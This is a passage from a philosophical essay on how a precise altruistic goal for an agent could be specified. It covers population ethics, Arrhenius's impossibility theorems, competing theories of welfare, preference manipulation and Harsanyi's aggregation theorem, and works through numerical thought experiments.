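Neutrality about adding people is hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose adding ten people at welfare level 3 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same ten at level 7. Then the two additions are equally good, even though all ten people would be better off at level 7.

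One might instead count only some people's welfare. If only people alive now count, an agent has no reason to prefer a blissful future to a hellish one for the time after everyone now alive has died. If only people who will actually exist count, the ranking depends on what the agent does. Suppose it can create either Eva with welfare 9 or Finn with welfare 1. If it is going to create Finn, only Finn's welfare counts, and creating him ranks above creating Eva. The agent can't consult this ranking before choosing, because until it has chosen there is no fact about whose welfare to include.

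A more careful proposal counts only the people who exist whatever the agent chooses. Take a couple's only surviving parent-to-be, Gina, and three options:

| | Gina | Her child |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 8 | never born |

When all three options are available, the child doesn't count, and A is best because Gina gains 0.1. If C is no longer possible, the child exists either way and counts, so B beats A by 17 to 9.1. Removing an option the agent wasn't going to take reverses its ranking of A and B. No single utility function over these outcomes can produce both rankings.

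Another version minimises harm, where a person's harm is the gap between their welfare and the best they could have had. People who never exist suffer none. This rule is neutral about adding a happy child if only one life is possible for that child. But suppose Gina's child could be at 9 with Gina at 8, or at 10 with Gina at 6. The first option harms the child by 1, the second harms Gina by 2, and having no child harms no one. Under this rule, Gina should therefore have no child, only because the child could have had a better life at her expense. If the choice is between two different children, such as Eva and Finn, neither is harmed and the options tie. Greaves reports attempts to repair this, for instance by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in the other.

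Finally, it seems too strong to say that outcomes with different people in them can't be compared, because that would apply even if one extra birth turned everyone else's bliss into misery. It would also leave gaps in the agent's ranking, which a rational agent can't have.

### Why every rule has a cost

A short argument shows why the Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid. Adding 1,000 people at 0.1 to the ten islanders at 8 doesn't seem to make things worse, because the new lives are worth living and nobody else is affected. The island now has 1,010 people and a total welfare of 180. If those 1,010 people all had 0.2 instead, the total would be 202. That outcome seems better, because welfare is higher and equally shared. Together, these two judgments imply that 1,010 people at 0.2 are better than ten at 8.

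Many philosophers respond by accepting that adding lives worth living can sometimes make things worse. But Arrhenius proved in 2000 that, given three modest conditions, any complete ranking of populations still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or the conclusion that an unequal population can be better than an equal one that has the same size and more total welfare.

Some people are willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves a stronger result that doesn't assume the conclusion is false. The result uses five conditions, and its proof compares five populations in a cycle. Here, levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels at which life is worth living.

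- V has many excellent lives and some miserable ones.
- W has fewer excellent lives, and everyone else is at level 3.
- X has a huge number of people at level 3.
- Y has as many people as X, but at levels 1 and 2.
- Z has all the excellent lives of V, and a huge number of people at level 1.

With the right numbers of people, each condition supports one comparison.

1. V is at least as good as W, because a large gain for enough people can make up for a loss to a few.
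2. W is at least as good as X. The condition behind this is that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding some terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. (Arrhenius needs the previous condition as well to get from there to W and X.)
3. X is better than Y, because everyone in X is equally well off and better off than anyone in Y.
4. Y is at least as good as Z, because raising enough people from level 1 to level 2 can make up for bringing a few down from the top.
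5. Z is at least as good as V, because adding good lives, however many, is at least as good as adding the miserable ones.

If all five hold, V is better than itself, so every consistent ranking must reject at least one of them. The average and critical-level rules violate the condition behind the last comparison, because under these rules enough barely good lives can count as worse than the miserable ones.

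The total rule has the advantage of violating only the condition behind the second comparison, but it implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 100 people in agony at −8 and 10,000 people at 0.1 have a combined total of 200, so the rule ranks them above the ten islanders at 8, whose total is 80. Someone willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion might well reject this one, because it also requires accepting any amount of suffering if enough barely good lives come with it.

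Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that this threatens the existence of a satisfactory moral theory. A precise altruistic goal is still possible, because the total, average and critical-level rules are all definite and an agent could follow any of them consistently. Whoever writes the goal has to decide which unwelcome implication to accept. Giving up transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C) would remove the contradiction, but a rational agent can't do that. Arrhenius adds that one can restate the results without transitivity, in terms of what an agent ought to choose, and that in some situations every available act is then forbidden.

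Critics can also question the conditions. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* isolates the assumption that having more people can always make up for a slightly lower level of welfare. Applied repeatedly, this assumption leads from excellent lives down to barely good ones. Much of its plausibility comes from the steps being small, so a critic could argue that welfare has a gap somewhere that no number of people can make up for, but would then have to say where it is. Knutsson rejects the pessimism about population ethics and thinks that largely correct answers appeared long ago.

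An agent may also never face a choice in which the rules disagree. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, suggest that the rules might all recommend the same climate policy. On the island, adding the new people would raise the total, the average and the critical-level value if they were at 9 instead of 3.

When the rules disagree, an agent might weight each one by its confidence that the rule is right. Suppose it gives the total rule a 10% chance of being right and the average rule 90%, and multiplies the average by ten so that both rules give the original island a value of 80. Adding ten people at 3 gains 30 under the total rule and loses 25 under the average rule. Since 0.1 × 30 is less than 0.9 × 25, the agent refuses. Adding 1,000 such people gains 3,000 under the total rule but loses only 49.5 under the average rule,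 so the agent agrees. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this method systematically favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives grows, even if the agent thinks those views are probably wrong.

### Preferences about a world without you

If welfare consists of how a life feels, someone who is never created has no welfare, and the formulas can leave them out. Leaving them out is harder if welfare depends on preferences, because a being can have preferences about worlds in which it doesn't exist.

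Suppose nobody has yet built the sentient version of the software that wants paperclips. An agent has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips, but building the software's factory would use 300 paperclips' worth, leaving enough for 700. The software would want as many paperclips as possible and wouldn't care whether it existed, so it would rank 1,000 paperclips and no factory as the best outcome. An agent that wanted to satisfy this possible being's preferences would make the paperclips itself and never create the being.

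It is odd to do that for nobody's sake, and it is hard to know where to stop. For every possible ranking of outcomes, one possible being holds it and another holds the reverse. If all these beings count equally, their preferences cancel out and the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. If they don't, someone has to choose the weights, much as someone had to choose the prior for Oesterheld's pebbles.

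The obvious fix, counting a being's preferences only in outcomes where it exists, can make the agent act against those preferences. Under this rule, 1,000 paperclips without the factory satisfy nobody, while 700 with the factory satisfy the software. The agent therefore builds the factory for the software's sake, although the software would have preferred that the agent not build it. If the agent also maximises total satisfaction, it can do even better by creating beings that are very easy to please, such as a trillion small minds that each want two plus two to equal four.

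Another approach is to count only frustrated preferences. On this view, creating a preference and satisfying it achieves nothing, so the trillion easily pleased minds add no value. Christoph Fehige defended a view of this kind, and Arrhenius quotes him as holding that it is intrinsically wrong to create people who will have even one unfulfilled preference. Since everyone has some unfulfilled preferences, an agent with this goal has a reason to prevent every birth. It would rank an empty world above one with ten billion wonderful lives in which the only frustrated preference was one person's wish to avoid a papercut. Few people who want to help others would recognise this as their goal, although it does capture the thought that a child who is never born misses nothing.

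### Identical copies

An agent might also have to decide how to count exact duplicates. If someone with a welfare of 8 has an identical copy with the same experiences, is the total welfare 16 or 8? Arrhenius's definition of a population doesn't answer this, because it allows each person to appear only once. The agent would first have to decide whether the copies are one person or two.

The answer can change what an agent does even when it has no control over how many copies exist. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, discusses a machine that creates one person if a fair coin lands heads and two identical people, in separate, identical rooms, if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, but must decide without knowing how it landed.

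Philosophers disagree about how likely such a person should think tails is. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 2/3, because if one repeated the experiment many times, two-thirds of the people created would be in a tails world. Armstrong sidesteps the dispute by asking which policy would be best as judged before the toss, when everyone agrees that the chance of tails is 1/2. The two copies are identical, so they will make the same decision. (Whether an agent may take this into account is a question that divides causal and evidential decision theorists.)

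Let the ticket cost x, and suppose welfare rises in proportion to money. An altruist who cares about the total counts both copies' gains if the coin lands tails:

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3. An altruist who cares about the average counts the typical gain:

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x.

This is positive only when x is below 1/2. At 60p, then, the total altruist expects the policy of buying to gain 10p, while the average altruist expects it to lose 10p. They agree about the coin and about everything else that could happen, and differ only in how they add up the copies' welfare. (A thorough altruist would also care about whoever sells the tickets, so Armstrong assumes that the seller is an unconscious machine.)

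An altruist with a critical level also buys at any price below 2/3, because the coin alone determines how many people exist and buying doesn't change the amount subtracted for each person. An altruist who counts identical copies only once buys at any price below 1/2, because the second copy's pound adds nothing.

The average altruist's limit of 1/2 assumes that the average covers only the copies. If it also covers n other people, the limit becomes

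2(1 + n) ÷ (4 + 3n).

This is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.65 when n is 10, and almost 2/3 when n is 1,000. An average altruist who cares about the rest of humanity therefore bets almost exactly as a total altruist does, for the same reason that the average rule gave a different result in the island case when there were 10,000 people elsewhere. For an altruist who counts identical copies once, the limit stays at 1/2 however many other people there are.

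Someone who watched one of these people pay 60p couldn't tell whether the buyer was an altruist who adds up the copies' gains or a person who thinks tails is more likely than heads. A selfish agent's choice is no easier to predict. Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define here than altruism, because a selfish agent has to decide which of the people the machine might have created would count as itself. Its limit is 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the answer.

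## What counts as benefiting someone

The examples so far gave people's welfare levels, such as the islanders' 8 and 3. An agent acting for real people has to work these numbers out, so it needs a welfare measure.

The measure covers only what is good *for* a person, which is narrower than what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, giving to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. The measure also counts only what is good for someone in itself. Clean water benefits people through its effects, such as less pain, so the measure has to specify which of those effects are good in themselves.

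### Three kinds of measure

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds, and philosophers still use his classification.

*Hedonism* measures welfare by the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, an agent needs to know how intense each experience is and how long it lasts. One objection is that the life of an oyster that feels only very faint pleasure would be better than a full human life of 80 years if the oyster lived long enough. If the human life contains a million units of pleasure and the oyster gets 0.001 units an hour, the oyster's life becomes better after about 114,000 years. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in quality, but then the agent also needs to know how to rank those qualities.

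Pleasures don't seem to share a single feeling. Quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy feel quite different. Parfit suggests that their common feature is that people want them while having them, and that a pain is worse the more unwanted it is. He mentions drugs that leave people's sensations unchanged but stop them minding, which we would still call effective painkillers. On this view, called preference-hedonism, the agent has to know what people want their experiences to be like. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused, and preference-hedonism implies that his life went better because he refused them.

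*Preference satisfaction* measures welfare by how far people get what they want, and stronger desires count for more. The agent needs to know what people want, how strongly they want it and whether it happens. On this view, people can benefit without feeling satisfied or even knowing that they got what they wanted.

An *objective list* contains things that are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. The agent can apply the list without knowing what a person wants, but somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item counts.

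The three measures can conflict, as they do when the agent must choose between paying for Mr Diaz's dentist and giving the money to his old village school. Hedonism favours the dentist, and so does a list that includes health. If all his preferences count, the agent gives the money to the school.

### A cruise or a better future

Suppose an agent wants to help Paul. It can give him a luxury cruise or raise by five percentage points the chance that humanity one day builds a utopia. Paul will never see the utopia, but after careful thought he asks for the second option. Only the cruise would give him any pleasure, so a hedonist agent gives him the cruise. Paul is furious that the agent did this for his sake.

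The same thing can happen when the preferences have nothing to do with morality. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. The agent has two options:

| | Sally's pleasure | Bob's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Both of them want option 2 and would still want it after any amount of reflection. The hedonist agent chooses option 1, which only the agent prefers, and so violates the Pareto principle. Mori's sum of self-regarding utilities gives the same result if the self-regarding part of Bob's utility covers only his own pleasure.

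Any measure except what people want overall is open to the objection that it leaves out something they want, and that someone other than the beneficiary decides what to leave out. How much this matters depends partly on whether there are objective facts about welfare. If pleasure is in fact what is good for Bob, an agent that gives it to him is paternalistic but not mistaken. If there is no such fact, the agent is imposing the values of whoever chose the measure. It is like a grandmother who buys a boy a wildflower guide when he wants a games console. She gets her way because she is paying, although neither of them is objectively right about what is best for him.

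In practice, most proposed measures stay fairly close to what people want. Pleasure seems to involve wanting, and knowledge does little for someone with no interest in it. The boy would also rather have the wildflower guide than nothing. But people sometimes prefer to be left alone, and then a measure can depart from what they want. A committed hedonist might conclude that an agent should force someone into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences for life, however strongly they objected.

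### Serving every preference

The alternative is to count everything a person wants. Paul then gets his chance of a utopia, and Sally and Bob get option 2. But the agent also has to serve preferences that few altruists would want to.

Some desires seem worthless. A man might long for the number of tennis balls in a distant box to be even, although he will never find out whether it is. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes that the man could do important mathematics instead. There is some reason to help such people. If the first man prays and weeps over the tennis balls, we can sympathise with him, and adding a ball takes almost no effort. It is harder to accept using a lot of resources to satisfy such wishes. If they count, and enough beings in distant star systems want paperclips, the agent should make paperclips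 with resources that could have saved lives, even though those beings will never know.

Other preferences are sadistic. Suppose a million people each have a desire of strength 0.01 for someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. The victim's desire not to suffer has a strength of 5,000. The sadists' desires add up to 10,000, so the agent brings about the suffering.

The agent could refuse to count sadistic desires, but preference satisfaction alone gives it no reason to. Suppose a million people each want the desert covered in paperclips with a strength of 0.01, and a conservationist wants it left as sand with a strength of 5,000. The strengths are the same as in the sadistic case, so an agent that counts only preferences has to treat the two cases alike. Anyone who thinks the suffering makes a difference is also using some other measure of welfare.

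### Accepting some imposition

One response to this dilemma is to accept that a helper brings its own view of a good life, and to limit how far it imposes that view. The helper wants people to have health, joy, friendship and knowledge, which most people want too. It doesn't force these on anyone, and it gives heavy weight to what people ask for, so the boy gets his console. If someone wants nothing the helper offers, it puts more of its effort into helping others. It can still respect and cooperate with people whose goals it wouldn't promote for their own sake.

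Defenders of preference satisfaction can answer that this helper isn't impartial, because people with unusual tastes get less help. Pointing out that most people share the helper's values doesn't answer this objection, since the sadists were a majority too.

Defenders of a narrower measure can say that the response concedes too much, because declining a request is different from imposing something. If the agent doesn't promote the utopia, Paul is as free to work for it as before. He has asked for help with a cause, and caring about someone doesn't require adopting all their causes. This is a good answer in Paul's case, but a weaker one for Sally and Bob, whose wishes concern only the two of them.

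The response seems better than serving every preference, but it isn't yet a precise goal. The ban on force is easy to state as a rule that the agent may choose only options the beneficiary prefers to being left alone. That rules out the machine but still allows Paul's cruise. "Leaning toward what people ask for" requires someone to choose a number, k, that sets how much preferences count. If the agent adds k times the strength of people's preferences to their pleasure, and Sally and Bob prefer option 2 by a combined strength of 4, it chooses option 2 when 4k is more than 1.

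### The father's sacrifice

Another objection to counting everything people want as a benefit to them is that it seems to make self-sacrifice impossible. In *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, Overvold argues that a sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and against one's own interest. If people voluntarily do what they most want, and what they most want when informed is best for them, no act can meet all three conditions.

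*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) discusses Overvold's example of a father who can't afford to send his four sons to college. He takes his own life, making it look like an accident, so that his life insurance will pay for their education. He knows that he would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life. Since he prefers the future in which he dies and his sons go to college, a theory that ranks whole lives by informed preference implies that this future is better for him and that he has sacrificed nothing.

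Heathwood answers that preference satisfaction can take another form. Instead of asking which life the father prefers, one can go through each life and add up the desires fulfilled in it, minus those frustrated, including desires he would only have later. With some invented numbers, this gives:

| | He dies | He lives |
|---|---|---|
| Desire that his sons go to college | +100 | −100 |
| Frustrated desires at the end | −20 | 0 |
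| Forty years of other desires | 0 | +400 |
| Total | 80 | 300 |

The father prefers the first life, but the second is better for him, so he has made a sacrifice. This is possible because knowing about a future desire doesn't always make someone act on it now. A person can know that visiting the dentist would satisfy more of their desires in the long run and still prefer not to go.

Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that leaves the person no worse off later. Alice spends Friday night working at a soup kitchen, although she would love to go dancing. Even if she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco all evening, she might have got more satisfaction at the disco, because she would have had new desires there, such as wanting to hear the song that was playing, and these count toward the disco's total. If she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at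 the soup kitchen, it is not obvious that she gave anything up.

Heathwood's answer allows for self-sacrifice, but it loses the main advantage of counting everything people want. An agent that maximises the father's total would stop him from sacrificing himself, against his informed wishes. Many people would want the agent to do so, but it would be imposing a measure of his good that differs from his own ranking.

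Adding up desires can also give implausible results. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. Every morning they will wake with a very strong desire for another injection, and they will always have enough of the drug. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If frustrating their desire not to be an addict counts for −500 and fulfilling each morning's desire counts for +10, adding up desires implies that they are better off after 51 days. Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, and that desire should count.

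Parfit therefore prefers to count only *global* desires, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The victim has a global desire not to be an addict. But the father's preference between his two possible lives is also about whole lives, so the problem with his case returns unless there is some reason not to count that preference. Heathwood objects that people's attitudes to their whole lives also change, so a person might judge the same whole life good at 30 and bad at 60.

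### Desires about one's own life

A natural reason not to count the father's preference is that it is really about his sons. Parfit makes a similar point by imagining that he meets a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again, and he never learns that the stranger was cured. If all desires count, the cure made Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. The case is known as the stranger on the train, although Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the train appears only in an earlier version in Parfit's book.

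Parfit's *Success Theory* counts only desires about one's own life. He illustrates it with an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the exile, however much he wanted them to live. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, this is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent. Parfit thinks this holds even if their lives go badly only after the exile's death.

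Overvold proposed a different restriction, that a desire counts only if the person must exist at the time for its object to occur. This excludes the stranger's cure and the sons' education. But Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, reports the objection that this restriction still counts a desire to do one's duty, even when doing it requires great personal sacrifice. Heathwood thinks both restrictions exclude too much. When a fan's team wins, something good seems to have happened in the fan's life, although the desire was about the team.

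Barrett's solution is to count only what a person wants for that person's own sake. A father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his, and the two desires can have the same object and strength. Barrett calls the person for whose sake something is wanted the *target* of the desire. Parfit wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the cure doesn't benefit Parfit. A parent can want a child to be safe partly for the parent's own sake, so the child's safety can benefit the parent too.

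This may look circular, because wanting something for someone's sake might just mean wanting it because it is good for them. Barrett replies that you can want something for someone's sake without believing it is good for them. For example, the parent of a contented villain might want him to become a decent person, for his sake, while believing that this would lower his welfare.

Barrett's distinction is plausible, but an agent would find it hard to apply. The father might book the same tutor and attend the same ceremony whichever desire he had, so his behaviour wouldn't show which one it was. The agent could ask him, but he might not know. None of these restrictions excludes worthless desires, since a man can want to count blades of grass for his own sake. They prevent some double counting, but they also bring back the first side of the dilemma, because Paul wants the utopia for other people's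 sake and so gets the cruise.

### Changing the preference instead of the world

So far the agent has satisfied preferences by changing the world, but it could instead change the preferences, as Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. If someone has a banana and wants an apple, the agent can give her an apple or make her want the banana.

Sometimes changing someone's preference seems right. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents might do well to interest her in painting or punk music instead. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon and disagree about whether to go to the sea or the mountains, both will be satisfied only if one of them comes to prefer the other's choice.

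But if only the amount of satisfaction matters, the agent has far too much reason to change people's preferences. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unfulfilled preferences and creates very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person will passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Everyone in the machine is perfectly satisfied, so on this view the agent should put everyone in it.

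Less extreme manipulation can also be the agent's best option. Suppose giving $1,000 to the village school would fulfil a desire of Mr Diaz's that has a strength of 10, while spending $5 on clever persuasion would make him want a certain pebble to stay where it is, with a strength of 1,000. The agent should manipulate him and keep the other $995.

Many people strongly prefer that nobody tamper with their preferences, but Zinke argues that this may not protect them, because the agent can change that preference first. This is harder to do if the preference also forbids changes to itself, but satisfying all of the person's other preferences could still outweigh violating it.

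Zinke considers a rule under which the agent satisfies people's actual preferences where it can, and changes them only where it can't. This handles the teenager and the machine, but Zinke argues that preference satisfaction provides no reason to adopt the rule. The reasons that come to mind, such as respect for autonomy, rest on a different value. In another of Zinke's examples, the agent could either feed a starving man or persuade him to want death. The rule fails in a variant where there is no food, because it then requires the agent to persuade him.

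### Original, idealised and later preferences

A simple fix is to judge every outcome by the preferences the person had before the agent acted. The machine and the pebble then gain nothing. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Mr Diaz gives up smoking on his own, an agent tied to his original preferences will keep buying him cigarettes. The agent could adopt his new preferences whenever anyone other than itself changes them, but then it could hire someone to change them.

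A second repair is to idealise preferences. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) traces one version to Henry Sidgwick, who considered what a person would want if they could perfectly foresee the consequences. On this view, someone who wants to go cycling because she doesn't know it will rain would be better off at home.

Idealising also helps to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. Telling the cyclist about the rain brings her preferences closer to what they would be if she knew everything relevant, whereas persuading Mr Diaz to love the pebble does not do this for his. However, the agent has to idealise the person as they were before the persuasion, because once Mr Diaz loves the pebble, he might go on loving it however much he learned.

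This seems the most promising of the repairs, but it requires the agent to predict what people would want if they knew far more than anyone ever does. More information also might not change bizarre or cruel preferences. Parfit imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and would most like to spend his life causing as much pain as he can without being detected. He notes that Sidgwick himself rejected the purely factual definition and required a person's desires to be "in harmony with reason". That requirement makes the measure depend on a judgement about what is worth wanting, much as an objective list does.

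A third repair is to ask people afterwards. This works in the dentist example, but sometimes making a choice causes people to approve of it later. In another of Parfit's examples, he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of whichever he chose. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. By this test, reading is better if it would leave him very glad and the party would leave him only mildly glad.

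That comparison still rewards manipulation. Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. But a "complacency pill" will make you want them and gradually forget your longing for your old life. Suppose the ratings are as follows.

| | Old life | New life with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Your rating now | 70 | 10 |
| Your rating while living it | 70 | 95 |

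Your present preferences favour the old life, while your later preferences would favour the pill. The agent could require both to agree before it does anything that changes your preferences. This would block the pill, but it would also block changes that you would resist now and be right to welcome later. It would also leave the agent unable to rank the options when your present and later preferences disagree.

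### Happiness as a belief

An agent can also make people happier by changing their beliefs, without changing their preferences or the part of the world they care about. Oesterheld's 2018 preprint *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* defines happiness as believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) similarly holds that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire.

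The new formula keeps the probabilities for each utility function u from Oesterheld's earlier one, but replaces u(h), the utility of the actual history h, with its expected value, given the person's physical state:

happiness = sum over all u of P(u | person) × E[u(h) | person].

E[u(h) | person] measures how well the person's goal is being achieved, as far as one could infer from their brain and body. Oesterheld's example is a woman whose main goal is to protect the environment. She has read about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts. If her memories contain evidence that the environment is in a bad state, the formula counts her as unhappy.

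Suppose Ruth wants her business partner to be honest. Her utility is 1 if he is and 0 if he isn't, and everything she remembers makes it 95% likely that he is, so her happiness by the formula is 0.95. If he has been stealing from her for years, it is still 0.95, although her preference is frustrated and the earlier formula would give her 0. An agent that wants to make Ruth happy therefore has no reason to tell her about the theft. On Parfit's Success Theory, by contrast, being deceived is bad for her if she wants not to be, even if she never finds out.

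Such an agent would not necessarily forge accounts for every dishonest partner, because Oesterheld's formula uses what the evidence really indicates, and forgery makes clean accounts weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose half of all partners are honest and have clean accounts, the other half are thieves, and clients who see signs of theft have a happiness of 0.

| Thieves' accounts that the agent forges | Clients who see clean accounts | Happiness of each of these | Average of all clients |
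|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| One in ten | 55% | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| All | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forgery makes the victims happier and the honest partners' clients less happy, and the average doesn't change. This assumes that the probabilities in the formula account for the agent's habit of forging.

However, this protection depends on the formula using the beliefs that people's evidence supports. Oesterheld regards this as a flaw, because people don't always hold those beliefs. He describes a man whose evidence supports a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year, but who puts it at 0.0001% and so is happier than the formula implies. If the formula used actual beliefs, and clients simply trusted clean accounts, forging all of them would raise average happiness from 0.5 to 1.

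Parfit also discusses theories that combine subjective and objective elements. For instance, a measure could count something as a benefit only if it is both real and wanted. Forged accounts would then not count as a benefit to Ruth. But the agent could still gain by making people want whichever real goods were easiest to provide, so the goal would also need a rule about changing preferences.

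## How to weigh one beneficiary against another

The welfare measures discussed so far apply to one person at a time. An agent with several beneficiaries also has to choose between options when one person gains and another loses. Suppose an agent has a free afternoon, a car and two friends, Bob and Carol. It has four options, and someone has picked a utility scale for each friend separately.

| Option | Bob | Carol |
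|---|---|---|
| a: drive Bob to a concert | 1 | 0 |
| b: drive Carol to a match and bring Bob a newspaper | 0.05 | 1 |
| c: drive Carol to the match | 0 | 1 |
| d: stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Option b is better than c for Bob and just as good for Carol, and it is better than d for both. The agent therefore has to choose between a and b.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that a few conditions settle the form of an altruist's utility function. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the assumptions:

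1. Every beneficiary's preferences between gambles meet the conditions of expected utility theory.
2. The altruist's preferences meet them too.
3. The altruist follows the Pareto principle. If all the beneficiaries are indifferent between two gambles, so is the altruist. If somebody prefers one gamble and nobody prefers the other, the altruist prefers it too.

It follows that the altruist's utility is

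W = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ + a constant,

where each u is one beneficiary's utility and the weights w can all be positive. (Everyone has to use the same probabilities. A later section covers people who disagree about them.)

The four options show why this holds. Let the altruist's utility be 0 for d, B for a and C for c. Now compare two gambles:

- an even chance of b or d;
- a 2.5% chance of a, a 50% chance of c and a 47.5% chance of d.

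Either way, Bob's expected utility is 0.025 and Carol's is 0.5. Both friends are indifferent, so the altruist must be too. Half its utility for b must therefore equal 0.025B + 0.5C, so its utility for b is 0.05B + C, which is Bob's utility for b times B plus Carol's times C. B and C are both positive, because Bob prefers a to d while Carol is indifferent, and Carol prefers c to d while Bob is indifferent.

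The general proof works the same way. The altruist's utility can depend only on the list of the beneficiaries' utilities, since the altruist must be indifferent whenever all of them are. For each person, including the altruist, the utility of an even mixture of two gambles is the average of the utilities of the two gambles. The function that takes the beneficiaries' utilities to the altruist's must therefore preserve averages, and any function that does so is a weighted sum plus a constant.

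The theorem's three assumptions don't determine the weights. The altruist prefers b to a if 0.05B + C is more than B, that is, if Bob's weight is less than about 1.05 times Carol's. Requiring equal weights doesn't settle the choice while the utility scales are arbitrary, because rewriting Bob's utilities as 10, 0.5, 0 and 0 would switch the altruist's preference from b to a.

Sometimes even the altruist's complete preferences don't reveal the weights. If Bob and Carol had identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 would lead to the same choices as weights of 1.9 and 0.1.

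Harsanyi saw in 1955 that each altruist might have different weights. Later he proposed choosing the utility scales so that the weights come out equal. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this, and they prefer his earlier view. (Mori's geometric mean of people's concern for each other is one way to get weights from outside the theorem.)

### Whether the altruist is adding up welfare

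Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of people's welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up utilities, which come from people's attitudes to gambles and need not measure welfare.

Suppose we have some independent measure of welfare, and Bob and Carol are both cautious about gambling with it. Each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. An even chance of 9 or 1 then has an expected utility of (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, the same as a certain 4, although the average welfare is 5. An altruist who gives both friends equal weight has to choose between two outcomes:

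| | Bob's welfare | Carol's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome P | 9 | 1 | 10 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Outcome Q | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2.24 + 2 = 4.24 |

In the table, the altruist chooses Q, while a utilitarian would choose P. Harsanyi answered that someone who maximises a sum of these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in "camouflage". His answer misses the objection, because the altruist and the utilitarian choose differently.

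There are better replies to Sen's argument. Mongin and Pivato point out that it shows only that utilities *might* fail to measure welfare. One could add assumptions that link utilities to welfare, and each set of assumptions would need its own assessment.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether an independent measure of welfare exists. Calling one cubic parcel "twice as big" as another is indefinite until someone specifies whether this refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Greaves argues that "welfare" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People could often say which of two lives was better, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one by using gambles. Greaves quotes the philosopher John Broome, who also doubts that we have a clear intuitive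 idea of how much better one thing is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison with temperature, which people could only rank from colder to hotter until thermometers gave it a scale.

This reply is convincing if all we know about welfare is which lives are better than others. It is weaker for a measure that has its own units, such as Bentham's intensity of pleasure multiplied by its duration. Someone who gives an agent that measure still has to decide whether the agent should choose P or Q. Greaves also accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* form of utilitarianism, because gambles provide a separate scale for each person but no way to convert between the scales.

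Those who reject gambles as a measure can rescale the utilities however they like, but the altruist's ranking still comes from a sum with one term for each person. The trade-off between Bob's good and Carol's therefore doesn't depend on how Dora is doing.

### A fair coin

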